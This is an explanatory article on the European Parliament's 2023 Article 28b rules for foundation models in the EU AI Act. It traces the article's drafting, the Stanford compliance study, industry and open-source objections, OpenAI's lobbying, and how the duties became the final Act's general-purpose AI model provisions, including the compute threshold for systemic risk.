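# Article 28b: the European Parliament's 2023 rules for foundation models in the AI Act

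## How the Parliament came to regulate foundation models, 2021 to June 2023

On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted Article 28b as an amendment to the draft AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The article would have placed duties, ranging from risk assessment to documentation, on every provider of a foundation model, regardless of how customers later used the model. A provider is the company or body that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Parliament defined a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. GPT-4, one of the language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a typical example. The article never became law in that form, but negotiators turned it into the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models.

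The Parliament distinguished foundation models from general purpose AI systems, which can be used in many applications they were not specifically designed for. Such a system may run on a foundation model, as ChatGPT runs on GPT-4. Until spring 2023, lawmakers argued almost entirely about general purpose systems.

### How an EU law comes about

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals for EU laws and sends them to two legislatures, the Parliament and the Council. Citizens directly elect the Parliament's members (MEPs), while the governments of the member states sit in the Council. The two legislatures decide on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposed act. Each first settles its own version of the law; the Council calls its version a "general approach". Negotiators for both then meet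 the Commission in closed talks, known as trilogues, to negotiate a single text, which the Parliament and the Council must each approve.

Within the Parliament, a committee prepares the position, and a member called the rapporteur drafts it. The AI Act had two lead committees, internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE), so it had two rapporteurs: Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The articles of an EU law are binding. They are preceded by recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislators give their reasons.

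### A scheme that sorts AI by its purpose

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* on 21 April 2021. The proposal was meant to address "risks of specific uses of AI". It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. Providers could sell high-risk systems only after meeting requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Spam filters and video games would face no new rules.

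Whether a system counted as high-risk depended on what its maker intended it for. In the memorandum to its proposal, the European Commission described the classification as "based on the intended purpose of the AI system" and modelled on product safety law. Some high-risk systems were safety components of products that already needed outside checks, for example in robot-assisted surgery. The rest were systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as scoring exams or assessing evidence for the police. The Commission had considered mandatory requirements for all AI systems, whatever their risk, but rejected them, largely to keep compliance costs down. Most respondents to its public consultation also favoured a risk-based law.

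This works well enough for a maker of exam-scoring software, who knows from the start what the product is for. A large language model has no such fixed purpose, since the same model can screen job applicants or write poems. A developer who sells access to it without naming a use has built nothing listed in Annex III, so the heavy requirements would fall instead on the firm that adapts the model for, say, hiring. *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation*, a legal analysis of the competing drafts, points out the difficulty that this firm would have to vouch for the quality of data another company had used to train the model. The developer itself would face little more than disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes. The word "chatbot" appears once in the proposal's 108 pages, according to Coulter and Mukherjee's Reuters article *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein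 in ChatGPT and generative AI*.

### The Council's answer of December 2022

The governments at first moved to write the gap into the law. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Under its new Article 52a, a general purpose AI system had no intended purpose, and selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

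France, which took over the presidency in 2022, took the opposite approach. By 17 May, national officials were discussing a French text that set requirements for general purpose systems, as Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Czech presidency finished the text, which the member states' ambassadors agreed on unanimously on 18 November 2022 and ministers adopted as the general approach on 6 December. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, after the ambassadors had settled the Council's rules for general purpose AI but before ministers adopted them.

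Those rules, in Articles 4a to 4c of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), extended the high-risk requirements to any general purpose AI system that someone might use as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Since the requirements referred throughout to an intended purpose, the drafters specified that for these systems "intended purpose" would mean possible high-risk use. Providers would also have to give firms that built their own products on the system the information they needed to comply.

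None of the high-risk requirements would bind general purpose systems right away. The Commission would first have to "specify and adapt" them in an implementing act, a set of secondary rules that it issues under the supervision of the member states. It would have up to 18 months after the law entered into force to do so. The Council had thus formally closed the gap but postponed the hard question of what accuracy or human oversight could mean for a system with no fixed task.

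Article 4c exempted providers from all the obligations if they excluded every high-risk use in the instructions, did so in good faith, and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. This exception became the main target of the Council's critics in the spring.

### The Parliament's drafting, April 2022 to June 2023

Benifei and Tudorache's first draft report, of April 2022, largely kept the Commission's approach to general purpose AI. When the committees debated it on 11 May 2022, Tudorache said that vendors of general purpose systems "need not worry" and would carry no regulatory burden, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*.

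One provision in the draft did concern generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. According to a press release by the European Parliament (2022), the rapporteurs wanted editorial content by "AI authors" to meet the high-risk requirements because of its potential to deceive. In an opinion also published by the European Parliament (2022), the rapporteur of its culture committee similarly proposed listing systems that create or disseminate machine-generated news articles.

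ChatGPT revived this idea in a broader form. On 6 February 2023 the rapporteurs circulated a revised Annex III, and PYMNTS, citing the Brussels news site Euractiv, reported that it now covered AI-generated text that readers could mistake for human writing. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Artificial intelligence*, described the entry more narrowly, as complex text that a system generates without human oversight. Helberger and Diakopoulos, in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), called it a last-minute addition, though only the wording was new. They also explained that a longer list would not solve the problem, because people use a tool like ChatGPT in so many contexts that it is hard to fit into any scheme based on classes of risk.

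Also in February, Tudorache still saw generative AI as a matter for another time, and told Reuters that it was "not going to be covered" in any depth in this law. His remark can be reconciled with the new Annex III entry, which added one use to the list without changing the scheme of sorting by use. He was ruling out a fuller treatment of the technology, but within weeks he was helping to write one.

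On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, the rapporteurs presented a draft on general purpose AI. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI* (Meyer, 2023) summarised it in *Fortune*, drawing on Euractiv's reporting. Providers would have to submit their systems to external audits of performance, predictability, safety and interpretability, look for bias in their training data and document the risks they could not remove. The draft already contained recognisable versions of much of Article 28b. It described general purpose AI as a system "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. By June, Parliament's text used almost the same words to define a foundation model, and the duties applied to the underlying model instead of the finished system.

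In March the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with existential risk from AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk was among the signatories. On 17 April twelve MEPs working on the Act replied in a public letter. They rejected some of the institute's "more alarmist statements" but agreed that powerful AI needed "significant political attention", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023). They wrote that rules aimed at high-risk uses were not enough, and promised to add rules for powerful general purpose AI to the Act. They also asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to convene a world summit.

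Eleven days of negotiation also began that day. Coulter and Mukherjee reconstructed them from interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks. Tudorache and Benifei proposed that companies with generative AI systems disclose the copyrighted material in their training data, and members from several political groups backed them. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted to go further and make companies ask rights holders for permission before using their works. His colleagues rejected this as too restrictive for a young industry. The negotiators had a text by 27 April. Tudorache told the reporters, "I was positively surprised on how we converged rather easily".

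Audits, bias checks and risk documentation had been under discussion since mid-March, so the account of a law written in eleven days is not quite right, though Parliament did move quickly. The April talks settled the copyright clause and the legal status of the models. On 26 April Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported, citing sources in the negotiations, that the rapporteurs had deleted an Annex III entry and that general purpose AI would not count as high-risk in itself. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal MEP, told Reuters that some people inside and outside the Parliament had wanted to ban ChatGPT or classify it as high-risk. The compromise was a separate article outside the high-risk chapter, with its own duties.

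IMCO and LIBE approved the report on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The Left was the only political group to withhold its support, while two groups on the right split, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The open dispute that day was over live facial recognition in public places, which the committees voted on separately. Foundation models caused no comparable dispute. The full Parliament approved the report on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's session summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Immediately afterwards, Tudorache asked the chamber to send the file back to committee for negotiations with the Council, and it agreed, according to the minutes, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The 14 June vote gave the Parliament's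 negotiators a mandate for the trilogue but did not create law.

### The reasons for the article

The European Parliament explained its reasoning in the recitals. According to recital 60e, foundation models can perform a wide range of tasks, including some their developers did not have in mind, so each model can end up in "countless downstream AI or general purpose AI systems". A flaw in one model can therefore reappear in every product built on it.

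Recital 60g addresses the firms that build products on foundation models. These firms have no control over how the model is developed, which the Parliament believed led to a "power imbalance". Take a small company that sells a hiring tool and uses another developer's model through an API, a connection to the developer's servers. Under the high-risk rules, the company must answer for bias in the data, but only the developer has the data. The company can't easily demand the data either, because small firms often face "take-it-or-leave-it" contracts, as the Parliament observed in recital 60a. By this reasoning, sharing responsibilities fairly requires the developer to carry some duties directly. The Parliament added that these duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems, and it exempted simpler pre-trained models that cannot be adapted to a wide range of tasks.

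A downstream firm's lack of control is a good reason to make developers hand over information, which the Council's text already did, but a weaker reason to regulate a model that no one has put to a high-risk use. *Paving the path* identifies whether to regulate such models as the real difference between the Parliament and the Council. It criticises both for not considering in their recitals why the law should govern a technology rather than its uses.

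In April 2023, outside experts made a more direct argument for doing so. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (2023), Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues argued that some harms are already present in the model. Models had reproduced private addresses and medical documents from their training data, and had produced hate speech against minorities. The experts wrote that such harms carry over into any product a customer builds with the model, and that only the developer can address them. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, published the brief with more than 50 individual and institutional signatories.

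The experts praised the Council's broad definition of general purpose AI but attacked its exception for providers who exclude high-risk uses. They compared such a disclaimer to the privacy notices that hardly anyone reads, and predicted that large developers would use it to pass all liability to customers with far less access to the model. They also warned that a law prescribing narrow benchmarks could lead to box-ticking, because researchers had no settled way to evaluate these models. The brief probably added to the pressure on the MEPs, whose letter followed within days, but it cannot have started the drafting, since the rapporteurs' March text was already a month old.

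Most of this reasoning predates ChatGPT. In recital 12c of its November 2022 text, the Council of the EU referred to the "nature and complexity of the value chain" and a "fair sharing of responsibilities", and concluded that general purpose systems needed "proportionate and more specific requirements". The Parliament reused all three phrases in recital 60g and applied them to foundation models. Similarly, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said in NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge* that the attention to generative AI had given the exemption "greater visibility", but that the exemption would have covered a wide category of AI anyway.

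Concern about what generative models produce and what they learn from came after ChatGPT. In recital 60h the Parliament singled out illegal content, copyright and misuse, and the duty to disclose copyrighted training material dates from the talks of April 2023. The Parliament was also late in becoming willing to regulate vendors. In May 2022, when Tudorache told vendors that they would carry no burden, the French presidency was already proposing requirements for them to the Council.

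## Objections to the draft and a test of compliance, May to November 2023

On 15 June 2023, the day after the Parliament's vote, four researchers at Stanford University published a study of whether leading AI developers already met the duties in the draft. Company executives, legal scholars and open-source developers were meanwhile objecting to those duties, mostly because they considered them too burdensome.

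Article 28b would have required every provider of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check the sources and bias of its training data, and reach appropriate levels of performance and safety. Providers would also have had to reduce energy use and make it measurable, run a quality management system, give downstream firms documentation and keep it for ten years. For generative AI there were three more duties: to tell people that they were dealing with AI, to build in safeguards against illegal content, and to summarise the copyrighted material in the training data.

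### The Stanford study

*Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) extracted 22 requirements for foundation model providers from the adopted text. Most came from Article 28b or from Annex VIII, a list of facts about each model that providers would have to enter in a public EU database. The paper kept the 12 that an outsider could judge from public information. Three concerned data (its sources, checks for quality and bias, and the use of copyrighted works), and two concerned computing power and energy. Four concerned the model itself (capabilities and limits, risks and their mitigation, benchmark results, and testing), and three concerned deployment, such as documentation for firms that build on the model.

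The researchers wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each of the 12 requirements, so a perfect total was 48. The two lead authors then independently scored ten providers, each on its flagship model. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All the authors settled the final scores in discussion.

BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience research project, scored highest, with 36 of 48 points, according to Tech Brew's *Stanford: Most large AI systems don't meet proposed EU requirements*. Google's PaLM 2 had 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 had 25 and Meta's LLaMA had 21. Three start-ups, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic, each scored less than a quarter of the possible points.

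Most providers did badly in the same four areas. Few disclosed the copyright status of their training data, and most reported energy use and emissions inconsistently. They rarely tested for malicious use or robustness, partly because the field had no settled standards for such tests. Many listed the risks of their models, but few described what they had done about them or how well it worked. The draft also required providers to explain why they could not mitigate the remaining risks, and none of the ten did. Klyman told Axios, in *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023), that without such disclosures "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are".

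Open and closed developers lost points in different areas. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes its models, earned 19 of the 20 points for data and computing. PaLM 2, which Google kept on its own servers, earned 11 of the 12 points for deployment. A company that controls access to a model can monitor how customers use it, which a developer can't do once the model is published. Closed developers also had reasons not to disclose their data. Bommasani and colleagues mention competitors and copyright liability, and they quote OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which the company withheld details of the model's size, hardware and training data because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

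The researchers nevertheless concluded that providers could comply. Taking the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on each requirement gives a total of 42, almost 90% of the maximum. At least one of the two was therefore already doing well on most of the 12 requirements, though this does not show that a single company could do well on all of them at once. For closed developers the obstacle is mostly commercial, and the researchers reasonably argue that if the law makes every competitor disclose, none loses much by doing so. Open developers have a harder time meeting the deployment requirements, as the researchers acknowledge.

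The scores also depend on scales that Bommasani and colleagues wrote themselves, because the law did not define how much disclosure was enough. They state that their reading of it is not a genuine legal interpretation. Judging compliance only from public information is fair for facts meant for a public database, but less fair for data governance, since a company can check its data for bias without telling anyone.

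The study left ten requirements unscored. Some were trivial, such as giving the provider's name, but others were among the hardest in the article: a quality management system, safeguards against illegal output, and "appropriate levels" of performance, safety and cybersecurity. As the study acknowledges, its scores therefore understate the difficulty of full compliance. Its claim that compliance is feasible applies mainly to disclosure. The law firm Fieldfisher, considering the May text as a whole, thought that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately.

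### Disclosure since 2023

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, where the study originated, later built the Foundation Model Transparency Index with researchers from other universities. The index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

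The fall is partly due to the team rewriting its indicators in 2025 and making several of them stricter. Much of the earlier rise came from reports that companies submitted at the team's request, which disclosed some facts for the first time. But some companies did become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies willing to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

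Training data and training compute were still among the most opaque subjects, two and a half years after the first study. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Companies that published their models were no longer reliably open about how they made them. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores reflect how much each company cares about transparency, and that market forces alone will probably not improve disclosure on many of the weakest topics.

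A newer benchmark supports the idea that documentation is feasible for developers who plan for it. *MÖVE* (2026), which evaluates language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation criteria taken from the AI Act. The average score was 26.9 out of 42. Apertus 70B, which Swiss AI designed with the Act in mind, scored highest with 38.

### Should the law regulate uses or models?

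On 30 June 2023 more than 150 executives published an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, the Council and the Parliament. The signatories included the heads of Siemens and Renault, the chair of Airbus's board, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, the three founders of the French start-up Mistral AI, and Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. They objected that the Parliament would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". They wrote that disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks would drive companies and investors out of Europe, but did not estimate the costs.

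The executives wanted the law to state only broad principles, which an expert EU body would apply and adapt in dialogue with business as risks became clearer. Yet the executives also listed some requirements that "must be enforced", including safety tests before release and a duty of care in developing models, both of which would apply regardless of how a model is used.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina who also signed the letter, had set out the legal argument in more detail a month earlier, in written evidence to a committee of the German parliament. *Expert Testimony on Generative AI* (Hacker, 2023) quoted at length from *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), his paper with Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer. Early versions of the paper had criticised the Council's text, and by May the three had extended it to Article 28b.

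The critics objected mainly to the duty to assess and mitigate foreseeable risks in areas ranging from health and safety to democracy and the rule of law. They argued that this in effect treated every foundation model as high-risk. Developers would have to work through hypothetical risks, they said, when the firms deploying the models could assess the real ones.

Hacker proposed three layers of rules. The first would apply to all models, combining existing law on data protection, discrimination and product liability with added rules on transparency, content moderation and sustainability. The second would require risk assessment and management only for specific high-risk uses. The third would give firms along the supply chain rights to the information they needed to comply.

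Defenders of the Parliament's approach answered that if foundation model developers were spared the work of compliance, other firms would have to do it. Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told *Fortune* that without the Act's rules the "full weight of compliance requirements" would also fall on the firms using the technology, which was more likely to stifle innovation (Shin, 2023, *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*). In December Stanford CRFM (2023) called it "myopic" to place all burdens on downstream developers, citing the same imbalance of bargaining power that the Parliament had cited.

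The disagreement is narrower than the letter suggested, since both Hacker and the executives accepted some duties on models. The two sides differ over which risks a developer can assess without knowing how the model will be used. A developer can test whether a model reproduces private records from its training data, one of the harms that Gebru and colleagues had described in April, but can say much less about the model's effect on the rule of law. The objection is therefore a strong argument for shortening the Parliament's list of risks but a weak one for not assessing models at all. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy took up the wider version of the objection in the negotiations.

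### The burden on small and open-source developers

The Parliament had exempted open-source AI components from much of the Act, but the last sentence of the exemption excluded foundation models. Six organisations protested in July 2023: GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future. In their joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, they accepted that many of the duties were justified and suited open development well. Open projects already rely on good documentation to attract contributors, for example. The organisations objected to the duties that assume the developer is a company.

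The paper identified the required quality management system as the biggest obstacle. Such a system is designed for a finished product whose purpose sets the standard, and it needs staff who know both the law and the technology. It was also unclear who would keep a model's documents for the required ten years if its makers were a loose group of volunteers, as EleutherAI was for nearly three years before it became a legal entity. Article 28b also named evaluation with independent experts as one way to assess a model, and the paper warned that this clause might force projects to hire auditors, although anyone can already inspect an open model. Volunteers usually train models on someone else's computers, and only the owner can accurately measure how much energy those computers use.

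The Stanford results make the energy argument look weaker than the rest, because EleutherAI scored 19 out of 20 for data and computing and so lost at most one point on any requirement there, including energy. The study did not score quality management or the ten-year rule, so BLOOM's first place does not refute the main complaint. Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, raised a similar concern about small commercial developers. He told Shin that companies like Google had "an armada of lawyers" and would cope, while start-ups might think twice about working in Europe.

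One reply is that a developer's lack of money does not make its model safer. EleutherAI's models run inside commercial products, so a flaw in them can spread just as a flaw in GPT-4 can. An expert interviewed in *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?* (Morrison, 2023) went further, arguing that open source was incompatible with safe deployment because no one can easily take responsibility for misuse. That would be an argument against publishing such models at all, but the Parliament had not proposed to ban their publication.

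The six organisations suggested two tiers instead. All foundation models that reach the market or go into service would have to meet a baseline of risk assessment, data governance, documentation for downstream firms, and the special rules for generative AI. The remaining duties, including quality management, would apply only to models that are commercially deployed or exceed a threshold. The AI Office, the new EU body in the Parliament's text, would set the threshold and review it periodically. The proposal is not entirely consistent, because the baseline includes the clause on independent experts that the paper criticises.

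In June Bommasani and colleagues had already suggested a different dividing line, based on influence. They proposed requiring only the most influential providers to disclose what people use their models for, such as medical advice or legal documents. The draft had no such duty. Their precedent was the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which puts extra duties on the very largest platforms. Unlike a line based on commercial deployment, one based on influence would cover a non-profit whose free model ends up in thousands of products. Neither group put a number on its threshold.

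### Could anyone tell what the duties required?

A provider reading Article 28b in 2023 would have struggled to tell when it had done enough to comply. It was unclear, for example, what level of interpretability was "appropriate" for a model whose own developers could not fully explain its output. The Stanford team set aside five requirements, including interpretability and safeguards against illegal content, because they would make more sense once the Act was in place. The draft required "adequate" safeguards in line with the state of the art but did not specify an acceptable failure rate. Even the best-known filters of the time could be bypassed. Perrigo (2023) noted in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that users could coax ChatGPT into writing phishing emails.

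Hacker gave the copyright clause as a practical example. It required developers to summarize the protected material in their training data, but even experts often disagree about whether copyright covers a given work. A developer that had trained on 20 million images might have to commission a legal review of every one. Hacker proposed letting developers list anything that might be protected and leaving authors to check for themselves. For illegal content, he recommended borrowing the detailed procedures of the Digital Services Act, under which users can report material and platforms must act on the reports.

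Some versions of the complaint overstate what the draft demanded. Providers could document the foreseeable risks that remained and explain why, rather than having to eliminate every one. The energy-saving duty would have applied only once the relevant standards were published. The Parliament was relying on a familiar approach in which the law sets the goal and harmonised standards, written later at the Commission's request, supply the detail. The executives had little basis for objecting to the approach itself, since they had asked for broad principles that an expert body would fill in.

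Nobody yet knew how to write some of those standards. Bommasani and colleagues turned 12 of the requirements into scales that two people could apply with fair agreement, which suggests that duties to disclose something could be made precise. For robustness or safety, they could only name the qualities a standard should cover. The objection therefore holds against the performance and safety duties, at least in 2023, but has much less force against the disclosure duties.

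### The missing audit and OpenAI's lobbying

One could also make the opposite objection, that Article 28b trusted providers too much. The rapporteurs' draft of March 2023 had included external audits. Under the adopted text, providers were to assess their models by "appropriate methods such as model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts". The words "such as" made evaluation with independent experts only an example, so a provider could argue that its own tests were enough. Article 28b also did not require an auditor's approval before release. Some read the text differently. The open-source coalition feared a duty to hire auditors, and the subheading of Morrison's article presented third-party audits as mandatory.

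The Stanford findings make the gap look serious, because if companies seldom disclose whether their safety measures work, outsiders have little reason to trust their self-assessments. But auditors would have lacked standards too. An audit in 2023 could have confirmed that a company had run the tests it described, but it could have shown little about whether they were the right tests. Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on regulators, who would need their own money and technical staff to enforce the Act.

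Suspicion that the companies had been treated leniently grew on 20 June, when Perrigo published documents in *Time* on OpenAI's lobbying. OpenAI staff first met Commission officials about the Act in June 2022. That September, the company argued in a seven-page paper sent to the Commission and the Council that "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" by itself, though customers might put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had lobbied with similar arguments. OpenAI also asked officials to drop a proposed amendment that would have classed AI systems as high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work. The text the Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not include that amendment.

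Sarah Chander of the campaign network European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, summed up OpenAI's paper as "trust us to self-regulate". An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company had supported the late introduction of foundation models as a separate category.

The documents prove that OpenAI wanted this outcome, but not that it caused it. The paper went to the Commission and the Council, but it was the Parliament that deleted the entry on human-like text. Members of the Parliament also had reasons unrelated to OpenAI for deleting it, such as Helberger and Diakopoulos's criticism of lengthening the list. The separate category also brought its own duties, which OpenAI did not obviously welcome. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms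 of the Act and that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon retracted the warning, saying that the company had no plans to leave.

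## From the trilogue to the rules on general-purpose AI models, 2023 to 2026

Spain held the Council's presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the member states. The Parliament had put the same duties on every foundation model, while the Council's text dealt only with general purpose systems. By the autumn they were moving towards a tiered approach, with modest duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable, or "high-impact", models. Developers of high-impact models would have had to let testers attack the model before release (red-teaming) and accept external audits afterwards, as Jascha Bareis explained in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The rapporteurs had dropped external audits from their own text that spring, so for these few models the compromise was tougher than Article 28b.

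The law firm Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises the Spanish presidency's 7 November proposal for enforcing the duties. The Commission alone would investigate breaches of certain foundation model duties, either on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could demand access to the model. For high-impact models it would rely on red teams of the company's own staff or qualified outsiders. The final Act kept the Commission's central role and its right of access.

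### "Mandatory self-regulation"

The talks broke down on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy refused to accept the stricter rules. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards, according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology. There would be no sanctions at first, and Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that they could follow only after repeated breaches.

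The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself". Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to "play in the top AI league". This was the broadest form of the objection executives had raised in June, but the paper did not apply it consistently. The code of conduct would also have covered the results of bias studies, which makes sense only if a developer can find some faults in a model before knowing its use.

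Agence Europe called the paper a U-turn, and for France it was, because the French presidency had drawn up requirements for general purpose systems in 2022. Bareis attributed the change to pressure from Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha, but he provides no documents in his essay to show it. The companies' interests fit his account, since Mistral's founders had signed the executives' letter and Aleph Alpha had scored poorly in the Stanford study. Wissing's remark suggests that the governments also had their own industrial policy.

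Critics replied that the rules would be mandatory only in name. Bareis asked how a rule could bind anyone without enforcement or sanctions, and repeated the objection that compliance costs would fall on downstream users. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that an Act without foundation models would be regarded as a "historic failure". Benifei had said on 15 November that leaving the rules to later implementing acts might break the deadlock, though he did not want this.

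The Commission meanwhile circulated a compromise. It kept two tiers, replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", and gave codes of practice a large role in showing compliance. The negotiators met for the last trilogue on 6 December and reached an informal agreement on 9 December, according to European Sources Online. The Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, includes the codes that the three governments wanted, but also imposes binding duties backed by fines.

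### What became of each duty

The final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, much as the Parliament had defined a foundation model. Article 53 sets the duties for all GPAI models, and Article 55 adds more for those with systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. *CHAPTER V*, an edition by the law firm Hannes Snellman, prints these articles with their recitals. The final Act treated the duties of Article 28b as follows.

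| Duty in Article 28b | Counterpart in the final Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and mitigate foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law | Art. 55(1)(b): assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level | Systemic-risk models only |
| Use only datasets under data governance, with checks on sources and bias | Annex XI: describe where the data came from and any methods for detecting unsuitable sources and bias | Reduced to documentation |
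| Reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability and corrigibility (how easily the model can be corrected) | No required level; Art. 53(1)(a) and Annex XI: document design, testing and evaluation results | Reduced to documentation |
| Reach appropriate levels of safety and cybersecurity, assessed by testing | Art. 55(1)(a) and (d): evaluation, adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity | Systemic-risk models only |
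| Involve independent experts, as one possible method | Recital 114: internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate" | No binding counterpart in the articles |
| Reduce energy use and make it measurable | Annex XI: state known or estimated energy consumption | Reduced to documentation |
| Give downstream providers documentation and instructions | Art. 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Kept, with an open-source exemption |
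| Run a quality management system | None for GPAI models | Dropped |
| Register the model in a public EU database | Art. 52: notify the Commission, which publishes a list | Replaced; systemic-risk models only |
| Keep the documentation for ten years | Art. 54(3)(b): the EU representative of a non-EU provider keeps a copy for ten years | Kept in part |
| For generative AI: tell people they are dealing with AI | Art. 50(1) and (2): inform users and mark synthetic output | Kept and extended, but placed on providers of AI systems |
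| For generative AI: build in safeguards against illegal content | No separate duty; recital 110 names illegal content among possible systemic risks | Dropped as a duty of its own |
| For generative AI: summarise copyrighted training data | Art. 53(1)(d): summarise all training content | Kept and broadened to all GPAI models |

The final Act also contains duties that Article 28b lacked. Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Office is part of the Commission, not the independent body the Parliament had wanted.

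*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, which Bommasani, Hau and colleagues at Stanford published on the day the Act entered into force, counts 25 requirements for GPAI models, most of them duties to disclose something. For models without systemic risk, it finds only one duty other than disclosure, the one on copyright. Legislators thus kept the duties that developers in 2023 could most clearly fulfil. They confined safety testing, which still lacked settled standards, to the companies with the most money to work out how to do it.

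The final Act changed who receives the disclosures more than what they contain. The Parliament had wanted much of the information in a public database, but the Act requires only one public disclosure specific to GPAI models, the training-data summary. The rest goes to authorities and downstream firms. A study like the 2023 Stanford test could therefore no longer assess compliance with most of these duties from the information the law makes public. Bommasani and colleagues also criticised the Act for giving independent researchers no right of access to models.

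### Which models carry systemic risk

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" that bring systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). The count includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

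A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

It is therefore at nearly four times the threshold. Using estimates from the research group Epoch, Bommasani and colleagues listed eight models from seven developers that met the threshold in August 2024, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large. The last of these was developed by Mistral, one of the European companies that had reportedly lobbied against the rules.

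Compute is a crude proxy for a model's abilities, since a better training method can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, but a company can calculate it in advance. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that a model will meet it, which may be before training ends. The provider can also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users or its access to tools. It can also change the threshold through secondary legislation.

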